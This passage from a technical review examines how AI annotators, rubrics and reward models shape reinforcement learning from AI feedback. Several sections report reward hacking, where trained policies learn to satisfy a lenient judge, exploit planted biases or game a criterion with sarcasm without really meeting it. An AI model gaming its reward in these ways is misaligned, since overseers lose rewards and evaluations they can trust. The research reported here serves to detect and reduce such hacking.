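| Justice | 6.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% |

For virtue ethics and justice, the paper reports the inverse figures, 71.1% and 93.8%, because the rejected justifications were more detailed. On this reading, the reward models correctly recognised the more detailed text. But they may have learned to reward detail instead of the moral theory, and the test can't show which. The 96.9% for utilitarianism is also unreliable, because the researchers found a position bias in that part of the human data.

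After reinforcement learning, all five policies were within two points of the original model. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues blame reward hacking by a policy too weak to meet the reward model's standards, but the reinforcement learning seems simply to have failed. Reward hacking should raise the measured reward, yet for every theory the reward models preferred the final policies' answers to those from imitation training in less than half of the comparisons.

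The results therefore can't show whether prompts based on different theories lead to different behaviour. Each theory also had its own scenarios, so comparing the reward models doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt either. A better test would be to label the same pairs five times, once per theory, and count how many preferences change.

### Changing the phrasing but not the meaning

*PReMISE* (2026), a paper on instructions for AI judges, gives a practical definition of a phrasing-only change, in which a model rewrites a criterion with new words and sentence structure without adding or removing any requirement. By this standard, Motif's reworded prompt was more than a paraphrase, because it added an instruction for the annotator to comment on its uncertainty.

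Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a large experiment of this kind. They took established prompts for judging dialogue, answers and other text, had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each, and gave all five versions to each of five annotators, including GPT-4o and the newer Kimi K2.5. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

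| What varied | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with almost no randomness in the answers | 0.89 |
| Instructions to human raters, paraphrased | 0.80 |
| Prompts to AI annotators, paraphrased | 0.40 |
| Nothing, at temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |

Paraphrasing the prompt changed the annotators' judgements about as much as sampling at temperature 0.7 did. The 0.40 average is from the paper's main table, but its text gives an even lower figure of 0.24. Agreement was highest (0.69) on whether an answer followed from the evidence, and among the lowest (0.28) on the overall quality of open-ended responses.

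Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning. One, for example, replaces "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a stricter requirement for a response. Human raters scored how well each prompt and its paraphrase matched in the task they described, and the average was 76 out of 100. Still, people who followed the same paraphrases agreed with each other far more than the AI annotators did.

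The effect on a learned reward could be smaller than these figures suggest. Subasic and colleagues had annotators rate single texts, and their measure counts a change from 7 to 8 as a disagreement. But a paraphrase that lowers every score by one point leaves the differences in reward between texts unchanged. They also found that paraphrases sometimes reversed the ranking of the models being evaluated, so the changes aren't always uniform. They didn't train any reward models or policies on the judgements.

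An annotator can also react too little to a change of meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for judging answers to health questions while keeping the answers the same. Gemma's verdict flipped in only 16.8% of the pairs and Llama's in 32.2%. An unchanged verdict can be correct. For example, an answer that doesn't mention seeing a doctor fails both a criterion that requires this advice and one that requires advising against it. But such cases would have to be very common to explain all the unchanged verdicts.

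Together, these results suggest that steering a policy through a constitution could be difficult, because annotators may change their judgement when only the phrasing changes and keep it when the meaning is reversed. The two papers used different annotators and tasks, so it isn't clear how often one annotator has both problems.

### Averaging over several wordings

How much a developer gains by averaging labels over several wordings depends on how much of the error the wordings share. Suppose that a label's error consists of a shared part b, which is the same for all wordings, and a part that varies between wordings with standard deviation s. If the varying parts are independent, the average squared error with K wordings is

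b² + s²/K.

With b = 0.10 and s = 0.20, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 0.22 for one wording, 0.14 for four and 0.11 for 16. Adding more wordings cannot bring it below 0.10. Paraphrases written by the same model probably share some quirks too, and these count towards b.

Full averaging needs K annotator calls per pair, or 2K if the developer also reverses the order of the responses, and Kundu and colleagues left it to future work because of the cost. The random draw in Constitutional AI needs only one call. Since the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, drawing one wording at random gives the same expected loss as averaging over all of them. Single labels are noisier, but that noise averages out, whereas the quirks of one fixed wording would become a systematic error. This plausibly explains the robustness that Bai and colleagues noticed.

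Subasic and colleagues report that combining several prompts made judgements much more stable. Using all five prompts took five times as much compute as using one, while their selective method took about twice as much and kept 86% of the gain in robustness.

The argument is weaker when the wordings differ in meaning, as the 16 principles do. If a principle about friendliness favours one response with probability 0.8 and a principle about illegal activity favours it with probability 0.2, the average of 0.5 is a compromise between the two labels, not a more accurate version of either. The weight of each kind of principle depends on how many there are. A developer who adds three more principles about politeness makes the policy more polite and reduces the influence of everything else on the list, perhaps without intending to.

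If the annotator favours long responses under every principle, that preference belongs to the shared part b. Averaging leaves it in the reward, and the labels will look consistent despite the bias. A panel of different models can help if the others don't have the same bias.

Another option is to ask the annotator once for the less harmful response and once for the more harmful one, then average a response's first probability with one minus its second. This is similar to reversing the order of two responses to reveal position bias. An annotator that gives the longer response 0.8 both times ends up at 0.5, while one that follows the instructions and gives it 0.8 and then 0.2 stays at 0.8. Averaging would remove a preference that ignores the question, but not a mistaken belief about what is harmful. It would also leave few useful labels if annotators ignored reversed instructions as often as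 they did in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*.

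## Rubrics and judge prompts used during training

A rubric lists criteria for one question, unlike a constitution, which applies the same principles to every conversation. In the rubric-based training that spread in 2025 and 2026, the policy writes several answers to a question. An annotator, which papers on this method usually call a judge, checks each answer against the question's rubric, and the result is the policy's reward. Like Google's direct AI reward for summaries, this method needs no separate reward model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer. Rubrics can also grade the reasoning in tasks where a program can check the answer.

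### How one disputed criterion changes the reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the reward as the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which cover typical mistakes, have a weight of 0.9.

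One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The table shows a shortened version of the question's rubric, applied to two invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | Disputed | Not met |
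| Interprets the patient's blood values | 0.3 | Not met | Met |

Answer A says to "correct the problem gradually" but gives no reason. A lenient annotator accepts this as an explanation, so A's reward is 1.7/2.0 = 0.85. A strict annotator doesn't, so A's reward is 1.0/2.0 = 0.50. Answer B's reward is 1.3/2.0 = 0.65 with either annotator, so the lenient one ranks A higher and the strict one ranks B higher.

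Most of these experiments train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward of all answers to the same question from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the spread of those rewards. If A and B were the only answers, the update would favour the higher-scoring answer equally strongly whether it led by 0.20 or by 0.15. One disputed criterion would therefore reverse the whole update for this question.

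An annotator that was equally lenient towards both answers would do no harm here. A would get 0.85 and B 1.00, so B would still win, as it does with the strict annotator. If every answer gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the question.

### Rubrics as Rewards in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions in each of the two fields. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote the scientific ones. Both models received a reference answer for each question and instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without further information. The average rubric has 7.5 criteria.

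The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with GPT-4o-mini as the annotator and compared two ways of scoring. The annotator either checked each criterion separately, with the formula above combining the results, or read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. The overall score worked best. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it beat scoring without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. Using the same four generic criteria for every question (correct, complete, concise and helpful) worked less well than using rubrics written for individual questions.

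Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with four different annotators, with and without rubrics.

| Annotator | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The table gives little support to their conclusion that rubrics make the choice of annotator matter less. The scores span 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without, but this difference depends entirely on the 7B model. Among the other three annotators, the range is 2.9 points with rubrics and only 0.5 without. The results better support the conclusion that a rubric can compensate for a weak annotator. With rubrics, using the 7B model as the annotator even produced a better policy than using the 14B or 32B model.

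In a separate test of the labels, rubrics helped annotators of every size tell a good medical answer from a worse one, and small annotators gained most. However, the test suits rubrics because a model made the worse answers, for example by removing or distorting information, and a rubric based on a good answer lists much of the information that should be there.

### Checklists with labels fixed before training

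Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used criteria to label pairs of answers before training. Qwen2.5 72B wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests and gave two answers a score from 0 to 100 on every item. The researchers averaged 25 such scores per item, and for items that code can check, such as the number of commas, they also averaged in a program's result. They kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score difference on any one item and trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on them with DPO.

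The same 72B annotator also scored answers without a checklist. The table shows the results on three instruction-following tests, alongside those of Skywork, a trained reward model.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Annotator without checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
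| Annotator with simpler checklist | 76.9 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| Annotator with full checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

Without a checklist, the annotator's labels made the policy slightly worse on all three tests. In one example that suggests why, the annotator judged translations into Spanish and gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

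The annotator stayed the same for both kinds of checklist, so comparing them shows the effect of the criteria's text. The 72B model wrote the simpler kind by turning the request into a list. For the full kind, it was first given answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. The full kind scored about two points higher than the simpler kind on two of the tests and no higher on InFoBench.

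The paper's title is too broad, because Skywork did better on general chat. Its policy won 44.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while the checklist policy won 36.2%. Checklists seem to help most when a request contains many specific demands.

### Changing only the annotator

Several experiments from 2026 keep the rubrics fixed and replace the annotator. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the annotator. A panel of three frontier models checked the results. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 82.9% of the time and gpt-oss-120b agreed 92.1% of the time.

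The gap widened during training. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the annotator had newly begun to credit were rejected by the whole panel. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, so by the end the policy was mostly learning to satisfy the annotator without meeting the criteria. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended, at 31.6%.

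Both annotators made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or covered the right topic but not the precise point, and they inferred claims that the answer never made.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared five annotators on the medical rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. Each annotator used the same prompt and gave one overall score. GPT-4o-mini graded the trained policies on HealthBench, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different developer, regraded most of them.

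| Annotator during training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 30.9% | 29.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% | 30.8% |

GPT-4o-mini looks like the best annotator when it also grades the result, but the policy trained with it scores three points lower with the other grader. The policy had probably learned some habits that only GPT-4o-mini rewards. *Autorubric* (2026) hints at the same problem. The annotator used in training counted 21 perfect answers to 81 test prompts before training and 30 after. A different annotator, grading newly generated answers, counted 25 before and 26 after.

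Answer length also affects the ranking. In one test with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, 97% of answers from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached the limit. The policy scored 20.8% on that test, below the untrained model's 26.6%, but it ranked third of the five when the limit was 8,000 tokens.

In this comparison GPT-4o-mini trained a better policy than gpt-oss-120b, the reverse of what Mahmoud and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues trained for only 100 steps, which may be too few for a policy to exploit a weak annotator much, but the reversal could also be due to chance. In a related test, they excluded answers on which two annotators strongly disagreed. Excluding 2% of the answers lowered the policy's score from 31.4% to 27.3%, while excluding 5% raised it to 33.0%. It's hard to see why a little filtering should hurt and slightly more should help, so scores may well differ by several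 points between training runs by chance, and the full range across the five annotators is only 4.3 points.

The appendix to *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that policies trained with the same rubrics reached comparable quality with each of three annotators, including one with 32 billion parameters and one with 235 billion.

Much smaller annotators can work too. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read a small model's internal state after it had processed an answer and a criterion, instead of asking it for a verdict. They fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from that state. The table shows how well each annotator reproduced GPT-4o's verdicts on a fixed set of answers (1 is perfect) and how GPT-4o graded the trained policy.

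| Annotator | Match with GPT-4o | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with any of the annotators raised the score well above the untrained policy's 0.232. The 1.7B probe produced the best policy and needed less than a tenth of the computing time of the 8B model's written verdicts. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger probes gave too many answers a score near the end of the scale. Answers to the same question would then get almost the same reward, leaving GRPO little to learn from.

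### Changing only the request to the annotator

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics the same and changed how the annotator had to respond. Under their standard prompt, the annotator critiques an answer on one criterion, then gives a verdict of true or false. They trained two small policies with Qwen2.5 3B or gpt-oss-20b as the annotator and tested each policy on four sets of questions.

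Asking the 3B annotator for its verdict before the critique raised one policy's average score by 2.7 points and the other's by about 1. Replacing the 3B annotator with the much larger gpt-oss-20b, with the prompt unchanged, raised the same scores by only 1.9 and 0.4 points. The researchers suggest that when the critique comes first, a bad one can lead a weak annotator to the wrong verdict.

This can't be the whole explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so a critique that follows the verdict can't influence it. Yet the policies scored about one point higher when the 3B annotator was prompted for a verdict and then a critique than when it was prompted for the verdict alone. Either the request for a later critique changed the verdicts, or the difference is due to chance.

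Zhang and colleagues also replaced true-or-false answers with scores from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b, the scores matched the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than the true-or-false answers did, but they led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Finer scores produce fewer ties, so more questions give the policy something to learn from.

None of these changes is a pure paraphrase, and the closest evidence on paraphrasing comes from robotics. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests vision-language models that reward a robot according to a written task description. Rewording the description could change a model's judgment of the same movement from failure to success. Models trained specifically to give robot rewards were much more consistent, though smaller than many of the general-purpose models. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward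 model for text that takes written principles as input along with the answers, so a developer can change what it rewards without retraining it. The paper lists as a limitation that the model's sensitivity to the phrasing of those principles is untested.

### Correcting a rubric during the run

If a reward model was trained on labels from a bad annotation prompt, the developer has to relabel the pairs and retrain the model. With direct scoring, a bad prompt affects the reward at every training step, but the developer can edit the prompt between steps, and the next answers will get the corrected reward.

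In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so they extended every checklist with a criterion that requires a direct response. Their method fixes all labels before training, so any change to the checklists means scoring the answers again.

Newer systems have a language model revise the rubric while the policy trains. In *AMARIS* (2026), the revising model looks for signs of reward hacking and records lessons. Its prompt gives the example of a criterion for wit that needed tightening because policies exploited it with sarcasm. Some criteria are off limits, and the prompt calls for minor changes or none while training is going well, because drastic changes can destabilise the policy. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that revision changed 45% of the criteria on HealthBench, and between 30% and 61% on two other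 datasets. Its analysis suggests that using the final rubric from the start may not work as well, because some criteria address errors that the policy makes only late in training.

However, this flexibility makes the reward depend on the revising model and its prompt as well, and rewards from before and after a revision are no longer comparable.

Someone also has to notice the problem before it can be corrected, and the training reward doesn't help with that. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward kept rising long after the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini had stopped improving. They propose a check that needs no other annotator. The policy writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less probable the same answers are when it can't. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In all four of their main training runs,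 the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel rated the policy highest.

The time a developer has for such checks varies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a system for planting known biases in an annotator and observing whether the policy exploits them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites an experiment with eight planted biases. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

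### Does the dependence move to the rubric's writer?

Detailed criteria shift some decisions from the annotator to whoever writes the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues tested the effect of changing the writer while keeping the annotator the same, using policies trained on HealthBench questions.

| Writer of the rubrics | Policy's score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, with reference answers | 35.9% |
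| Physicians | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 31.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 31.1% |
| No rubric | 23.9% |

Even the worst rubrics raised scores by seven points. Without reference answers, the choice of rubric writer changed scores by up to 3.1 points, about as much as the choice of annotator did in the other experiment. Showing o3-mini the reference answers raised scores by 3.5 points, more than any change of writer did.

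*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It presents DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes principles for each question before critiquing the answers. In a preliminary test, ordinary models' judgements barely improved when they used principles they had written themselves, but improved significantly with a filtered selection of principles, which suggests that the benefit depends on the quality of the principles.

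The annotator still matters, because even explicit criteria leave room for interpretation. In one case from Liu and colleagues, the rubric required the answer to state clearly that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 out of 5 to an answer arguing that overriding the refusal could be justified, while a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 18 annotators ranged from 56% to 85% in accuracy on difficult, disputed criteria, where guessing would give 50%.

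A good annotator can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare answers from before and after training with gpt-oss-120b. The models preferred the trained policy's answers when they were given the rubric, but without it they preferred the original model's answers, on 78.4% of prompts according to *Checking the Checkers*. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, probably because most criteria reward an answer for mentioning something and few penalise it for adding something false.

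Rubrics therefore add a second source of error without removing the first. But developers can read them, and can sometimes find a fault quickly. The full rubric for the bicarbonate question includes the pitfall "Does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast. Gunjal and colleagues intend pitfalls to be phrased so that avoiding the mistake earns reward, but an annotator that checks whether an answer satisfies this pitfall could reward the answer for leaving the risks out. Dropping all pitfalls made no difference to their policy's score. They suspect this is because models write pitfalls that are too vague, though confusing wording may be another reason.

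Another published rubric is for a chemistry question about "immulcifiers", probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The reference answer is a single sentence that doesn't mention them, but the model that wrote the rubric still added an important criterion, worth about 13% of the reward, for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. A policy that points out that the word doesn't exist could lose that 13%, and a stricter annotator would withhold it more reliably.

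## Which measures of label quality predict the trained policy

Labelling a few thousand pairs costs much less than training a policy, so a developer choosing an annotator or a prompt would like to decide from the labels alone. Researchers measure label quality in several ways, and these measures can rank the same annotators or prompts differently. In Google's summarisation experiment, the prompt with higher label agreement gave a less accurate reward model but a policy that raters preferred.

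| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | AI labels and human labels | Whether errors are random or systematic, and how strong each preference is |
| Agreement corrected for chance | The same labels, after allowing for lucky matches | The same two things |
| Consistency under an order swap | Verdicts on one pair in both orders | Errors that don't depend on order |
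| Consistency on repetition | Two answers to an identical prompt | Any error the annotator repeats |
| Consistency across wordings | Answers to two phrasings of one request | Errors that occur under every phrasing |
| Reward model accuracy | The reward model's ranking and a reference ranking on held-out pairs | The size of the reward gaps, and errors on outputs unlike the held-out ones |

### Agreement beyond chance

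Two raters who answer independently still agree some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose people judge that 90 of 100 answers meet a rubric criterion. One annotator also passes 90 answers and agrees with the people on 90 of the 100. Given how often each passes an answer, chance would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Another annotator passes every answer, so a policy could learn nothing about this criterion from its labels. It also reaches 90% agreement, but its chance agreement is 90% too, so its kappa is zero.

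Correcting for chance matters less for pairwise labels. If the experimenter shuffles the two items, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement minus one. PaLM 2 L's 78% agreement on summaries becomes a kappa of 0.56, and annotators rank in the same order on both measures.

Kappa doesn't reveal a preference for length either. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) notes that people chose the longer response in roughly 70% of the usable comparisons in a well-known set of chatbot votes. An annotator that always picks the longer response would have a kappa of 0.4 on those comparisons. A simple check is to split the pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response. This annotator would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

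Agreement is also a poor guide to scores. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tested 13 annotators on answers from nine models. They found that annotators with high percentage agreement could still give very different scores, and only the best and largest matched people reasonably well.

### Separating bias from random flips

*Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) treats each combination of model and prompt template as a separate annotator. It compares a range of templates on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data, the same sources Lee and colleagues used. The choice of template significantly affected performance, and the annotators' agreement with people was mediocre.

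Strict accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the annotator picks the human choice in both presentation orders. Average accuracy takes one of the two verdicts at random, so a pair with conflicting verdicts counts as half right, as in the robot experiments.

An annotator with 70% average accuracy and 55% strict accuracy changes its choice when the order of the responses is swapped on 30% of pairs, and is wrong in both orders on 15%. It is right on 79% of the pairs where its choice stays the same.

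Like He and colleagues, the researchers measure position bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. If the annotator samples its answers with some randomness, it also flips verdicts by chance, and these flips make the bias look smaller than it is. With a flip probability of q, Wei and colleagues recover the underlying accuracy for each order as

(observed accuracy − q) / (1 − 2q).

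Observed accuracies of 74% and 56% in the two answer orders suggest a position bias of 18 points. If random noise flips each label with probability q = 0.1 in both orders, the underlying accuracies are 80% and 57.5%, and the bias is 22.5 points. A developer can estimate q by asking the annotator each question twice in the same order. If the flips are independent, the two answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% for q = 0.1.

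The corrected figures describe the annotator's underlying preferences, but the reward model learns from labels that still contain the flips. The observed accuracy therefore indicates how weak the training signal will be, and the corrected bias indicates the direction of its error.

Getting the same verdict after swapping the order of the two responses is only modest evidence that a label is right. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four annotators and reports that 60% to 69% of these consistent verdicts matched the reference.

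### Separating wording from noise

Bellibatlu and colleagues measure how much of an annotator's inconsistency comes from the wording of the prompt. Their benchmark has 880 items with human labels, and they tested 25 annotators from six providers. Each annotator answers each item four times, twice with one phrasing and twice with another. A typical change is from "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?" The effect of wording is

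agreement across wordings − agreement on repetition.

If an annotator gives the same label on 97% of repeated prompts and 90% of reworded ones, rewording lowers its consistency by seven points. An annotator with rates of 75% and 73% is less consistent overall, but its drop is only two points because its labels already vary so much on repeated prompts that rewording adds little further variation. The researchers therefore don't interpret the drop when agreement on repeated prompts is below 90%.

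Rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell most when annotators rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, about three times as much as on the next most affected task. It was more stable when they chose between two responses or two passages. This is compatible with He and colleagues' results in favour of separate scores, since some of the loss may come from uniform shifts in the ratings, which don't affect the differences in reward. Within a model family, the number of parameters didn't predict stability.

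*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a large effect of wording in a much smaller sample. Two annotators judged ten questions 20 times with each of two prompts, and the majority verdict changed between prompts for five of the 20 pairs of annotator and question. One prompt also asked for a step-by-step evaluation, so the prompts differed in more than phrasing. The majority verdict can also change by chance if an annotator is evenly split on a question.

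An annotator that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still be sensitive to trivial features of the text it judges. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), the local annotators ran without randomness, so any change in a verdict came from changes to the text. Adding informal fillers changed around 12% of a Llama model's verdicts and about 2% of a GPT model's. This sensitivity may matter more for training than sensitivity to the prompt, because the policy controls its own style and can learn whatever style the annotator favours.

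Poor consistency is a reason to reject an annotator, but good consistency isn't enough to choose one, because an annotator that always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent. None of these studies trained policies on the labels, so they don't show how much inconsistency a policy can tolerate.

### Reward model accuracy and the trained policy

Reward model accuracy is the quality measure that has been tested most thoroughly against trained policies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures it on 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and other skills. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

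The researchers first used 113 reward models to select answers. A version of Tülu 3 8B from before preference training wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers it selected.

They then trained the same Tülu model with PPO on 17 different reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

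| Reward models | Benchmark score | Selecting from 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tülu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 2 built on Tülu, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 3 deliberately poor, built on Tülu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

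Accuracy separated bad reward models from decent ones. Malik and colleagues trained the bad ones on flipped preferences, and the worst of them left the policy 16 points below its starting level. Above a benchmark score of about 50, though, accuracy no longer predicted the policy's score. Among the nine models in the top row, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models and such a narrow range of results.

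A mismatch between the reward model and the policy did more harm than low accuracy. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, barely improved the policy, while one that scored 49.8 improved it by six points. The higher-scoring model came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tülu and differs only in later training. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the top-ranked reward model.

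The way the final policies were chosen may have hidden some differences between the reward models. The result reported for each reward model is its best policy from any point in training and across a variety of settings. A reward model that ruins the policy late in training, or works only with carefully chosen settings, would therefore look better than it would in ordinary use.

The same pattern appeared with earlier benchmarks, including the original RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even reports that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores tended to go with worse trained policies. In robot control, too, accuracy against the simulator's reward was only loosely related to how much the learned reward helped.

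This is only indirect evidence about annotators, because Malik and colleagues didn't vary the annotator alone. It suggests that experiments comparing two annotators should use the same base model for both reward models and have both annotators label the same prompts. Otherwise, a mismatch in base model or prompts could easily outweigh the difference in label quality.

### An accurate reward can teach slowly

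Selecting the best of 16 answers depends only on the order of their scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. One part of RewardBench 2 tests this with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 0.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.2. Both correct answers score above the wrong one, but the gap between them is five times the gap between "green" and "brown". Training would therefore favour "red" over "green" much more strongly than "green" over "brown".

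*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite problem, in which the scores of all likely answers are too close together. Its measure is reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the policy writes. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers.

For example, a policy might write answers A, B and C 33% of the time each and a nonsensical answer D 1% of the time. Two reward models could both rank the four answers in the correct order and use the full scale from −1 to 1.

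| Answer | Probability | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 33% | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| C | 33% | −0.9 | 0.90 |
| D | 1% | −1.0 | −1.00 |
| Reward variance | | 0.61 | 0.04 |

In the simplest kind of policy, which stores one adjustable number per answer, training without a KL penalty initially changes that number at the rate

probability × (reward − average reward).

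For A, this is 0.33 × (1.0 − 0.02) = 0.32 with the wide spread and 0.33 × (1.00 − 0.93) = 0.023 with the narrow one. Both reward models have perfect accuracy, but the policy initially learns to prefer A about 14 times more slowly with the second. The second model's large gap is between D, which the policy rarely writes, and everything else.

Razin and colleagues prove that this slowness can persist. For language models in general, the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is ten times higher. For the simple kind of policy, they also construct a reward function that orders almost all answers wrongly but still trains the policy quickly, because it gives one good answer a high reward and the policy soon learns to write that answer.

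A reward model can also suit one policy and not another. If it distinguishes only between answers that a stronger policy would write, a weaker policy's answers will get almost equal scores, and that policy will learn little.

With a KL penalty, a narrow spread limits how much the policy can change as well as how fast it changes. By the formula for the best policy, training with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of A over B by e²⁰ with the wide spread and by only 2.7 with the narrow one.

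GRPO's rescaling would remove most of the difference between the two reward models unless D is in the sample, but it magnifies errors as much as real differences. Overrating B by 0.06 would place it above A under the reward model with the narrow spread, but not under the one with the wide spread.

The researchers tested the theory with Pythia 2.8B as the policy and another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They varied how many training pairs came from the policy itself. They also compressed the stand-in's scores while keeping its ranking, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with a narrow spread of scores. All rewards were on a common scale.

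| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, narrow spread | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

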